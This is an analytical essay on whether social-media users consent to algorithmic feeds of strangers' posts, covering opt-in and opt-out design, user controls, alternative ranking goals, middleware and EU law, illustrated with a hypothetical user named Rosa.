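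Suppose Rosa joined Facebook in 2010 to see her friends' posts, and years later found strangers' videos among them. When she signed up, she couldn't have known about a feed that didn't exist yet. Her agreement also wasn't specific, because she accepted the whole service at once. Nothing she did showed that she wanted strangers' posts, or that she was happy for software to pick them using her viewing history.

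Facebook does better at offering a real alternative. The Following view is free, leaves out recommended posts and doesn't cut Rosa off from anyone, although she has to give up ranking. She can also withdraw from the main feed by switching to that view. How much this helps depends on whether she knows the view exists and whether her choice lasts.

### What users know about their feeds

In 2015, many people didn't know that Facebook filtered their friends' posts. For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) asked 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, whether a post would appear in their feed if a friend shared it with all her friends. The interviews showed that 25 of the 40 didn't know that software might leave it out. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The title quotes a participant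 who had never seen a friend post anything and had concluded that they weren't close.

The researchers then showed people everything their friends had posted next to what Facebook had selected. Many were surprised or angry, especially about missing posts from close friends and family. But 21 of the 40 participants came to appreciate the filter, often because the hidden posts were dull. Two to six months later, 24 of the 30 who replied to a follow-up were at least as satisfied with their feeds as before.

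People who would have agreed if Facebook had asked them still haven't given permission, just as a neighbour who takes a ladder without asking doesn't have permission even if the owner would have lent it. Most of these people may have been willing to agree, as a defender of Facebook could say, but the six who became less satisfied might well have refused.

Later surveys suggest that many users still don't understand their feeds. In 2018, 53% of American adults on Facebook said they didn't understand why some posts appeared and others did not, according to Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works*. Only 14% thought that ordinary users had a lot of control. *Forced Feed* (2026), by Cybersmile, a charity that campaigns on this issue, reports an October 2025 survey of 2,000 people in Britain. In that survey, 40% said they didn't understand how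 social-media algorithms work, and 36% felt in control of what they saw. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so they don't show a trend. In a Euroconsumers survey of 3,351 people on growing up online in five EU countries, 42% said they didn't notice algorithms shaping their feeds, according to the Lisbon Council.

Users can notice strangers' posts more easily than they can notice filtering, because the posts are in front of them. For *Revealed* (2026), the think tank IPPR had 1,000 British users sort the top four posts in their feeds into categories, and reported twice as much content from strangers as from friends and family. So people can probably tell that their feeds have changed, but they are less likely to know why a particular post is there or how to refuse others like it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users didn't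 know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence recommendations. In the Cybersmile survey, 77% knew about such buttons, but only 50% knew that they could reset their recommendations.

Some users also know more about filtering than others. In Eslami and colleagues' study, every participant who opened Facebook more than 20 times a day knew about the filter. Ren and Jiang also found more awareness among frequent users and the better educated in *The impact of social media usage on algorithmic literacy among Chinese adults* (2026), though their 951 participants were not a representative sample. The same notice could therefore leave some users much less informed than others.

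### Staying with the default

People tend to keep whatever setting they are given. When employers enrol staff in a pension unless they object, far more staff save than when they have to sign up. The evidence on feeds is less direct. Only about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had been using the Following tab, but some of the rest may have preferred the main feed.

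Eslami and colleagues' follow-up suggests that some people keep the default out of ignorance. Of the 30 who replied, 13 had started using Facebook's existing feed settings for the first time, most of them to try the options for sorting posts. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have wanted to please the researchers, but the 13 people's earlier inaction is weak evidence that they had chosen the default.

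Users have a harder time refusing recommended posts when the settings that limit them expire. Meta says tapping "Show less" on Facebook lowers the scores of similar posts only "temporarily". Instagram's following feed lasts only until the user closes the app. Rosa can accept recommended posts by doing nothing, but if she opens Instagram ten times a day, she has to switch to the following feed 3,650 times a year to refuse them.

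This arrangement would do badly under the standard European regulators apply to consent for data use. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, wrote that companies may not make it harder to refuse than to consent. The opinion concerned advertising based on people's behaviour, so it doesn't settle what Instagram must do with its feed. Even so, a refusal that lasts only until the app closes is a poor way to withdraw consent.

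Some people in the Facebook study gave up looking for the option to see the newest posts first because it kept moving. The effort of finding it again was one reason a few participants used Facebook less. If a company wants to count inaction as agreement, it should at least keep the setting in one place.

### Leaving when friends stay

Companies can also argue that people who dislike the new feed would leave, so those who stay have accepted it. Silence can express agreement. If a choir leader says that rehearsals will move to Tuesdays unless anyone objects, and nobody does, the singers have agreed, because they heard the proposal, knew how to object and could do so without leaving the choir. The companies' argument fails when these conditions are missing.

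The philosopher David Hume made a similar point about people who supposedly consent to a government by staying in the country. A man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't accept the captain's authority just because he doesn't jump into the sea. Leaving Facebook is much easier, but users who leave still lose something they didn't agree to give up.

Much of the difficulty of leaving a network comes from the other people on it. Rosa can close her account, but she can't make her sister, her schoolmate and the library move to another network with her. The EDPB gives the example of parents who rely on a platform to hear about their children's activities. It also notes that people who leave may lose followers, messages and contacts built up over years. They have a legal right to take their data with them, but a list of friends is of little use on a network those friends haven't joined.

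Leaving a platform gets harder with time, which makes later changes to its terms especially hard to refuse. Someone who dislikes the terms on the first day loses almost nothing by leaving, but after ten years they may have hundreds of contacts there. The EDPB therefore thinks that losing access can do more harm when a platform introduces a demand for consent or payment after people have joined. The same reasoning applies to feeds that started with friends' posts and later added strangers' posts, though it applies less well to TikTok, where users saw strangers' videos from the start.

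Staying is also weak evidence of approval. In Eslami and colleagues' follow-up, six people were less satisfied after learning about the filter, but only one person in the whole group reported leaving Facebook, so at least five of the six stayed with a feed they liked less. Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment provides a starker example. On average, its students wanted to be paid to leave TikTok on their own, but would have paid to have everyone leave together.

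The argument is more convincing for people who know of a lasting, easy-to-find following feed and still open the main one. They could see their friends' posts without recommended posts from strangers, so it's fair to treat their use of the main feed as acceptance. A company that wants to rely on this argument has a good reason to offer such a feed.

### Is personalised content necessary?

A company doesn't need consent to use personal data if it can't provide its service without the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this exception in July 2023 in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had objected to Meta collecting data from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and linking it to people's Facebook accounts. A German court asked whether Meta needed to do this to fulfil its contract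 with users, and mentioned personalised content as one possible reason.

Under the CJEU's strict test, a company's use of data must be "objectively indispensable" to something integral to the contract, meaning that the company couldn't deliver the main service without it. It isn't enough for the data to be useful or mentioned in the contract. The judges accepted that users benefit from content that matches their interests, but personalisation did not appear necessary to them because a social network could offer an equivalent service without it.

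The CJEU left the question of personalised feeds to the German court, as Barczentewicz points out in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case*. He also asks whether the CJEU's comments extend to data that Facebook collects on its own service, which feeds rely on heavily. The GDPR also lets companies use data without consent for a "legitimate interest" that users' rights do not outweigh. The judges doubted that a wish to improve the product could justify data collection on Meta's scale, but they didn't rule it out.

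The judgment also concerns how a company uses data, not whose posts it shows. Rosa might resent TikTok's unpersonalised feed of popular videos just as much, but the CJEU's reasoning about personalisation wouldn't help her.

### When consent to a dominant company is free

In response to another question from the German court, the CJEU said people can freely consent to data use by a company that dominates the market. But dominance is an important factor because it may leave them unable to refuse without detriment, and the company must prove that consent was valid. Users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the network, and the company must offer those who refuse an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The CJEU also said users should be able to consent separately to the use of data from Facebook and data from elsewhere. By the same logic,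 a user should be able to accept ranking of friends' posts but refuse recommended posts from strangers.

Regulators have since taken a stricter view of payment. The EDPB thinks large platforms should consider offering a free version without behavioural advertising, and that whether they do is particularly important in judging consent. In 2025 the European Commission ruled against Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission argued that people depend on Meta's services for their social lives, and that those who refuse consent risk isolation as well as a fee.

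Barczentewicz's *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta* objects that the CJEU had expressly allowed dominant companies to rely on users' consent and to offer a paid alternative. On this view, it remains legally contested whether a choice between paying and consenting is inherently coercive. The dispute over fees matters less for feeds, since Facebook and Instagram already offer free following feeds. It matters more whether an alternative is equivalent if users have to find and select it again each time.

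### Opt-in, opt-out and forced choice

A company can ask for agreement in three ways. With opt-out, strangers' posts appear unless the user turns them off. With opt-in, they appear only if the user turns them on. EU lawmakers considered and rejected this approach for personalised recommendations. With forced choice, the user has to choose a feed with or without strangers' posts before continuing.

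The number of users who get recommended posts can depend more on how an app sets up the choice than on what users want. Suppose that, of 100 hypothetical users, 40 want strangers' posts, 30 don't, and 30 have no opinion. Half of those with an opinion will change a setting that doesn't suit them, and those without one never will. If recommendations are on by default, 85 users end up with them, compared with 20 if they are off by default. If the app requires a choice, everyone with an opinion picks the feed they want and the rest split evenly, so 55 users get recommendations.

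| Method | Users who get strangers' posts | Of these, users who said yes | Users with a feed they don't want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-out | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| Opt-in | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Forced choice | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The share of users who get strangers' posts ranges from 20% with an opt-in to 85% with an opt-out, even though the same 40% want them in each case. A company with an opt-out could cite the 85% as proof that the posts are popular, and a critic could cite the 20% as proof that they are unpopular, but neither figure measures how many users want them.

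In this example, opt-out gives 15 people posts they never agreed to, while opt-in causes 20 people to miss posts they would have liked, including some that could have introduced them to new interests. If the aim is consent, showing people posts they never agreed to is the worse mistake. But opt-out gives more people the feed they prefer than opt-in does here, and forced choice does better than both.

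Most experts preferred an opt-in to the opt-out pop-up in Australia's draft law, according to Pearlman. Associated Press' *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026) describes a notification that would let new and existing users choose their default feed. This would be a more visible opt-out if users could dismiss the notification and keep the recommended feed, or a forced choice if they had to answer it.

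Forced choice has its own problems. A new user who follows nobody has an empty following feed, so the comparison is unfair at sign-up. The app could ask again after a month, when the user has seen both feeds. The design of the question can also change the answers. In the example, if all 30 people without an opinion tapped a bigger, brighter button for recommended posts, the number who said yes would rise from 55 to 70 without anyone wanting the posts more.

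### Would people just click the prompts away?

One objection to asking users for consent is that people get tired of being asked. Cookie banners on European websites request permission to track visitors, and many visitors click whatever makes the banner disappear. A reflexive click is no better evidence of consent than silence. In response to this fatigue, the European Commission proposed a voluntary pledge by businesses to make these choices simpler.

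But cookie banners are tiring mainly because there are so many. Someone who visits 20 new websites a week may see about 1,000 banners a year. Someone with four social-media apps would answer four questions about feeds, if each app saved the answer. With feeds, users can also see what they are choosing between, which is rarely true of cookies.

The objection is stronger against asking for every kind of permission separately. Specific consent might require one question about strangers' posts, another about ranking and a third about data from other websites. Few people would read them all carefully. Designers could reasonably ask about strangers' posts first and leave the finer choices in the settings.

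Fatigue is also a reason not to keep asking people who have already refused. If Rosa turns down recommended posts nine times and accepts on the tenth, she may have changed her mind, or she may just want the prompts to stop. An app that makes her choose the feed of accounts she follows at every visit tires her in the same way, except that only people who refuse recommendations have to keep answering.

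## Can users steer their feeds, and could feeds serve other goals?

Few apps let users turn off recommended posts permanently, but most let them influence which ones they get. Since late 2024, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and Threads (Meta's competitor to X) have added tools for doing so. How much a tool can do depends on which part of the software it changes.

| Control | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
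| --- | --- | --- |
| Following tab | The software gathers posts only from followed accounts | The ranking, on apps that rank this tab |
| Muting or blocking | The software drops one account's posts | Similar posts by other accounts |
| "Not interested" | The post and others like it get lower scores | Posts that score well enough anyway |
| Topic list or slider | Posts on a topic get higher or lower scores | Posts the software files under another topic |
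| Written instruction | An AI model interprets the words and adjusts the recommendations | The user's history, which still counts |
| Reset | The software starts learning the user's interests again | The formula and the pool of posts |

Only the following tab keeps out strangers' posts altogether. The other controls mostly affect which strangers' posts Rosa sees, so they can make her feed more pleasant, but they don't address the complaint that she never asked for those posts.

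### What happens after a tap on "not interested"

Facebook launched its buttons in 2022 as "Show more" and "Show less", and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to an update to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Meta (2022) explained on its AI blog that the buttons were hard to build because taps are ambiguous and rare. Someone who taps "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible may want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars. A person might use the buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day, and Meta had "a few orders of magnitude" less data on taps than on other interactions. If that means a factor of 1,000, Meta gets one tap for every 1,000 other interactions.

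Meta's engineers therefore trained a model to predict likes and shares first, and then adjusted it using the taps. For this adjustment, they compared posts that people wanted more of with posts they wanted less of. Engineers usually treat every post a user ignores as a negative example, but so few people tap these buttons that the model would have predicted almost no taps for most users and hardly changed their feeds. The model makes predictions for every user, including people who have never tapped the buttons, by generalising from users with similar histories.

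So when Rosa taps "Not interested" on a dog video, she also helps Meta predict what other people dislike. Her own feed depends on the model's prediction of what she meant, which draws on her past likes. Likes and "Not interested" taps can conflict. Meta noticed that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same, perhaps because they have had enough of it.

This prediction becomes one term in the post's score, so a post can still rank highly if the software predicts enough likes, replies and viewing time. On Facebook, the effect of a tap also wears off. Suppose wedding videos score 70 for Rosa and baking videos score 60. One tap takes 20 points off wedding videos, which puts them at 50, below baking. If the reduction halves every week, the two are tied after one week, and wedding videos lead 65 to 60 after two. The same will happen with any reduction that wears off, unless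 Rosa's behaviour changes too.

### Asking in plain words

A reset clears the history behind a user's recommendations instead of acting on a single post. Instagram announced one in November 2024. Christoph Trattner, who researches news recommenders, explains in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) that users can keep the accounts they follow, and the app then personalises the feed again from what they do next. This suits people who have changed or whose feed has gone wrong. But someone who wants to remove one interest has to reset all the others too, and if they keep watching the same kinds of video, they may well get much the same feed again.

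Instagram's next tool, "Your Algorithm", lets people correct one interest at a time. It shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations, and they can add topics or ask for less of them. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the company launched it for Reels in the United States in December 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026, and brought it to the main feed in June. Instagram also now discloses more about some recommended posts than most feeds ever have, with a label such as "From Running" that tells users which interest led to the post and lets them change it.

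Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes a reporter's test of the tool. The reporter asked for snowboarding, and the first Reel they later saw was labeled "snowboarding" but showed skiing. This is only one anecdote, but a similar mistake would matter more to a user who asked for less snowboarding, because they could still get snowboarding videos that the software had mislabeled as skiing.

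Facebook began letting users adjust their recommendations with written instructions on 13 October 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can type what they want into a chatbot prompt that covers the main feed and Reels. Meta says the recommendations respond immediately. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question after someone taps "Not interested", which could clarify whether they are tired of the person posting or the subject of the post.

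Even so, a written request doesn't fully determine what a user sees. According to Trattner, Meta says it combines instructions with its existing signals. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when a user adds an interest, Meta gives it extra weight for a limited period. A temporary boost makes sense for a new topic, since the software has no record yet of how the user responds to it. But if Rosa asks for posts about local history and then scrolls past them because she is tired, her behaviour will count against her request just as the boost runs out. She may have asked for them because she knew she wouldn't choose them in the evening.

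Threads users can adjust their feeds for three days by making a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and describes what they want. This is easy and the time limit is clear. However, anyone can read the request, which is fine if it is about basketball but not if the user wants to stop seeing posts about miscarriage or debt.

TikTok's "Manage Topics" has sliders for broad subjects such as travel and sport, but TikTok says these don't remove a subject entirely. Its keyword filters are stricter, because they aim to exclude videos that match the user's chosen words. They can still miss videos that avoid those words, and may block harmless videos that use them.

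### Do the controls work?

The best-known test is *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Its figures describe YouTube as it was then. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none for the control group. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected one.

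| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
| --- | --- |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

For every 100 unwanted recommendations someone in the control group got, a similar person whose clicks sent "Not interested" would still have got 89. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics because doing so could create echo chambers. That policy is reasonable for news, but few people who tap "Not interested" on a diet video probably knew about it.

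A later test found that the same button worked well. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic until YouTube put more of that topic on their homepages. Each account then tried one way to remove it. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" on homepage recommendations worked best, removing 88% of the recommendations on the topic on average. It had little effect on the videos YouTube suggested beside the one playing, but watching the topic had not changed those much either.

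The two results are compatible. The automated accounts clicked repeatedly and had no other history, while Mozilla's volunteers clicked when they felt like it and often had years of viewing history. Mozilla's team also looked for videos similar to a rejected one, whereas Liu and colleagues looked for videos on an assigned topic. YouTube may also have improved the button between the two studies. Most likely, repeated clicking works, at least on the homepage, and the occasional clicks that most people make achieve much less.

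TikTok publishes some figures on its own tools in the risk reports that EU law requires. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok's 2025 report measured how many people had adopted these tools, not how the tools changed the feed. One figure, for March 2025, is 2,619,937 users in the EU, under 2% of TikTok's roughly 160 million monthly users there at the time.

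The number of people who use a tool doesn't show whether it works, since a filter may work very well for the few who need it. Isola argues that the test should be whether a measure reduces how often, and for how long, people get harmful runs of similar videos. TikTok's main measure against such runs requires nothing from the user. Its software tries to avoid recommending a series of videos on themes that are acceptable once but may do harm through repetition. The company gave no figure for how much repetition it allows. As evidence that the remaining risk was only medium, it cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But those removals don't measure whether a sad teenager still gets a fifth video about loneliness, because all five may follow the rules.

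### How long should a refusal last?

Trattner gives the example of someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness, and who spends two weeks reading and watching everything about it. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness because two weeks of activity suggests the user was interested. Trattner asks why behaviour from last month should count for more than a deliberate request made today.

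Trattner mainly proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for a stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Suppose Rosa pauses celebrity weddings for 30 days, and on the tenth day she watches a wedding video her schoolmate has sent her. If the software treats the pause as just another signal, it can start to rebuild the interest at once. Under Trattner's rule, it would have to wait until day 30. He would let "show less" buttons adapt to later behaviour, as long as users know this. A pause would apply only to unsolicited recommendations, so Rosa could still search for wedding videos and see them from accounts she follows.

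The case for this rule is stronger because people do try to restrict their own future behavior. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most of those offered time limits used them. Pausing a topic is a similar attempt, and a pause that ends at the user's first lapse is of little use to them.

However, a firm rule makes the software's mistakes last longer. If it applies "no more illness" too broadly, Rosa could miss a month of posts about her local hospital without knowing it. Trattner accepts that topics overlap and that classification will be imperfect. He says the app should show how it interpreted a request, let the user correct it, and explain what will replace the removed posts. That explanation matters because if the software simply moves on to the next most engaging topic, Rosa may see posts about divorces instead of weddings.

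Outsiders could check whether a platform keeps to a stated period. Researchers could ask volunteers to exclude a topic for a month and record whether it came back early. They would find it much harder to check whether a topic excluded "temporarily" came back too soon. But no control helps people who never open the settings, and Trattner says better controls can't replace safe defaults for them.

### Could a feed aim at something other than engagement?

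All these controls adjust a formula still designed mainly for engagement. Designers could instead change the goal, for instance by asking people which posts they value. Asking after every post would be too disruptive, so companies ask a small sample. They train a model to predict the answers from what they know about the user and the post, then add its predictions to the scores used to rank posts for everyone.

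For years, YouTube has asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and predicts ratings for the viewers it didn't ask. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and in 2021 it announced that it would make more use of such answers, according to Nieman Lab's *Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want*.

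If people with strong feelings are more likely to answer the survey, the model will learn their tastes. The model also predicts answers partly from behaviour, so it can bring back some of the confusion it was meant to remove. A survey about single posts also can't show that someone who liked each of 40 videos still wishes they had stopped after ten.

A company could also aim for long-term retention, favouring posts that keep people coming back months later even if they spend less time in the app today. It can't easily tell which of 10,000 posts made someone stay for a year, so it usually gives different formulas to different groups and waits. Facebook's analysts did something similar when they sent some people fewer notifications. Visits fell at first, and a two-week test would have led the company to reject the change, but over about a year these people became more satisfied and used the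 app more.

Retention is an imperfect measure of value, though, since people may come back out of habit or because their friends are there. Software that optimizes for the longer term can also gain more by changing its users' tastes, as in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues.

A third approach, called "bridging", favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. In an invented example, a town has 80 tenants and 20 landlords, and four posts are competing for the top of Rosa's feed. The bridging score here is the proportion of tenants who approve multiplied by the proportion of landlords who approve, so a post that either group dislikes can't score well.

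| Post | Chance Rosa replies | Chance she calls it worth her time | Tenants who approve | Landlords who approve | Everyone who approves | Bridging score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Landlords are parasites" | 12% | 20% | 80% | 5% | 65% | 0.04 |
| "Tenants should stop whining" | 10% | 10% | 5% | 70% | 18% | 0.035 |
| How the deposit rules work | 3% | 75% | 60% | 55% | 59% | 0.33 |
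| Sunset over the town hall | 1% | 40% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 0.38 |

Ranking by replies puts the insult to landlords first. So does a simple vote, because tenants outnumber landlords four to one. Ranking by the survey prediction puts the post about deposit rules first. Bridging puts the sunset first, which illustrates the common objection that bridging rewards posts too bland for anyone to dislike. A designer could multiply the bridging score by the chance that Rosa finds the post worth her time, which would rank the deposit rules (0.25) above the sunset (0.15).

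X uses a more elaborate version in Community Notes, which lets volunteers attach explanations to misleading posts. The software infers each volunteer's viewpoint from their past ratings, without asking which side they are on. It then models each rating as:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for their approval and the note's helpfulness stays low. Helpfulness is high only when people like a note more than their viewpoints would predict, and X generally shows a note to everyone only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of about 1.7 million notes had never reached the public. A feed could be less strict because it only has to put posts in order, but it would still need enough ratings from both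 sides to score a new post. Software can avoid this wait by scoring the text instead, as in the ranking by Stray and colleagues that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down.

A more serious worry is that bridging may disadvantage people who belong to neither large group. If tenants and landlords would both rather not hear from the town's homeless residents, bridging will bury those residents' posts, although they may be the ones the town most needs to read. Designers also have to decide which divisions to bridge, since a feed that bridges left and right may do nothing for a quarrel between young and old.

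### Would companies lose users?

The best review of the evidence suggests that companies can pursue aims that reduce engagement without losing users. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with experts from industry and universities. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people more likely to keep using an app, and that retention could increase further if the ranking also used signs of quality, such as approval from a varied audience, or users' answers to questions about particular posts.

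The review found that changes to ranking could alter how often people reported experiences such as harassment, but seldom moved satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. Few people used the controls companies gave them, but the preferences those people expressed agreed well with other measures of quality. Much of the evidence comes from companies' internal tests, which outsiders can't examine, and companies have little reason to publicise failed changes.

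In *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that feeds aim at "long-term user value", meaning what people would want on reflection and looking ahead. The experts want companies to disclose what their formulas optimise and to give every user a choice of feeds, including one designed for long-term value, which should be the default for minors. To test whether a feed delivers that value, companies would exclude a group of users from design changes for a year or more, compare them with everyone else, and publish the results.

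This last recommendation would help with the problem raised by Facebook's notifications, where the short-term result was misleading. It would also make it harder for a company to call retention "value" without checking. But someone still has to decide what to measure in the two groups, and if the company measures only visits, a year-long experiment will show only which feed produces the most visits.

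### Letting someone else do the ranking

A platform could also keep storing posts and connections but let users pick an outside company, charity or hobbyist to rank or filter the posts. Such services are usually called "middleware" because they sit between the platform and the user. A writer for The Markup, tired of telling YouTube not to recommend objectionable channels to a son who loved chess, wanted a menu of recommenders that might include "hate-free" recommendations or "GothamChess's picks", from a popular chess channel. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University promoted middleware in 2020 as a way to reduce the power of large platforms without breaking them up.

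Bluesky already works partly like this. Anyone can write a program that produces a feed and run it on their own server. When Rosa opens the feed, Bluesky's app sends a request to that server and receives an ordered list of post identifiers. Bluesky then fetches the posts, leaves out any from accounts she has blocked, and displays the rest. The feed's author chooses the sources and the order, so one feed might show every new post about birds and another only posts by a user's quieter friends. Rosa can switch between feeds without losing her friends, which she can't do when she moves to another network.

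Quelle and Bovet (2025) studied five million Bluesky users up to May 2024 in *Bluesky: Network topology, polarization, and algorithmic curation*. They found that people had created many custom feeds, but that few users seemed to have adopted them. Bluesky passed 40 million accounts in late 2025, while Facebook has more than three billion monthly users. So only a minority of people on a fairly small network have made much use of custom feeds, and they had chosen that network over larger rivals.

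Effort is probably part of the reason. Researchers at Princeton University built Bonsai, a tool that lets Bluesky users describe their ideal feed in plain English, as Schwarz (2026) reported in *What happens when social media users take back control?* A user might ask for funny posts about dogs and news of Arsenal football club, but nothing distressing or political. A language model suggests accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, which the user can edit. The user then ranks subjects and chooses between recent, popular and relevant posts.

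Fifteen people tried Bonsai for an average of 12 days. Most enjoyed shaping their feeds, and one of the researchers said participants "felt liberated from the algorithm", but they also found that building a feed took considerable effort. The participants were volunteers on Bluesky, who are likely to be keener on such tools than most people, so the effort would probably put off more people elsewhere. Middleware can reduce this effort by letting users adopt feeds that others have built. *Teachable agents for end user empowerment in personalized feed curation* proposes software that learns from the user's guidance, partly because a single set of rules for a whole platform works badly for people who don't fit its norms.

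Privacy is a harder problem for Facebook than for Bluesky, where posts, likes and follows are public. If Rosa lets an outside service rank her Facebook feed, the service needs to read her sister's posts, which her sister meant only for friends. Rosa can't consent on her sister's behalf. Facebook once let outside apps collect data about their users' friends, which is how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people through an app that only about 270,000 had installed. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford who is sympathetic to middleware, treats privacy as one of its main unsolved problems in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021). One partial solution is to run the ranking on Rosa's own device, so that her sister's posts never reach the outside service.

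Someone also has to pay for the service. If it used an AI model to assess 500 posts a day for each user, at a hundredth of a cent per post, it would spend about $18 a year per user, or $18 million a year for a million users. It could charge a subscription, but people are used to free feeds. If it sold advertising instead, it would have the same reason to keep people scrolling as the platform it replaced. Platforms could share their advertising revenue, but they are unlikely to do so with competitors voluntarily.

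People might also choose feeds that are worse for others. The Markup's imagined menu ran from "hate-free" to "full-on hate", and Kalra's results on TipTop suggest that some people would pick the second. A user who knowingly picks such a feed has more choice than one who drifts into it, but that doesn't help the people it targets. The platform could still remove illegal posts before any supplier ranked them.

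Large platforms have little reason to give outside rankers access to their posts, and those rankers can't serve the platforms' users without it. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* therefore argues that the European Commission should interpret existing law broadly enough to promote a choice of outside services. It also says that most of the largest platforms have made the feeds they already offer without profiling hard to reach, or have failed to preserve users' choices. Platforms could undermine a choice of outside services in the same ways if they controlled where the menu appeared and how often their own feed was restored.

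## What does European law require?

The European Union regulates feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call it the first supranational regulation to address the transparency of recommender systems and users' control over them. The DSA gives users some say over how a feed uses their data, but very little over whose posts it contains.

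Some of the Digital Services Act's rules apply to online platforms in general. Others apply only to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the main enforcer against these large platforms, but users' organisations can also sue in national courts.

### The rules, article by article

Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the most significant criteria behind their recommendations and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". According to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021), the draft as it stood in 2021 was stronger and would have made platforms disclose the relative weight of each parameter. Under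 the final text, a company can explain that replies count for a lot because they show interest, but Rosa still can't work out why an insult ranks above a photo of a garden.

Article 27 also requires platforms with several options for ordering posts to let users pick one and change it at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the place where the posts appear. It does not require platforms to create such options.

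Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to provide an option without profiling for each of their recommender systems, so a company can't comply by offering it for its main feed but not its short-video tab. The profiled version can still be the default, because a 2021 proposal to make personalised ranking opt-in failed.

Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise distort their ability to choose freely. Designers call such tricks "dark patterns". A hidden "off" button is an obvious example. It is less clear whether a ranking formula counts as part of an interface, so the article may not cover the way the software finds posts that provoke Rosa. It also excludes practices that consumer and data-protection law already cover, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out.

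Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including how the design of their recommender systems contributes, and then to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Because these duties don't depend on users choosing anything, they could help people who never open the settings. But the company and the regulator decide what to change, so a user who dislikes strangers' posts gains no right to refuse them.

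None of these articles entitles anyone to a feed of followed accounts only. The table applies Article 38 to four feeds described earlier.

| Feed | Profiling? | Followed accounts only? | Enough for Article 38? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's Following view | No | Yes | Yes |
| TikTok's popular videos | No | No | Yes |
| X's Following tab, set to "popular" | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Facebook's main feed | Yes | No | No |

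TikTok's popular videos satisfy Article 38 even though Rosa may follow none of their creators. X's "popular" setting probably does not, even though it shows only posts from accounts she chose, so X would need another option to comply, such as its "recent" setting. Article 38 therefore addresses complaints about the use of personal data, but not the complaint that users are shown posts they did not ask for.

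### Does a choice of feed have to last?

In 2025, Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but users struggled to find them and the apps soon switched back to profiled feeds. In April, the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator. When talks with Meta also failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam, as Golunova recounts in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (2025). It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases, because a Dutch parliamentary election was due on 29 October.

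Bits of Freedom also complained that Meta had put the unprofiled feed behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages, according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*. EDRi (European Digital Rights) is a network that includes Bits of Freedom, so this is the claimant's account.

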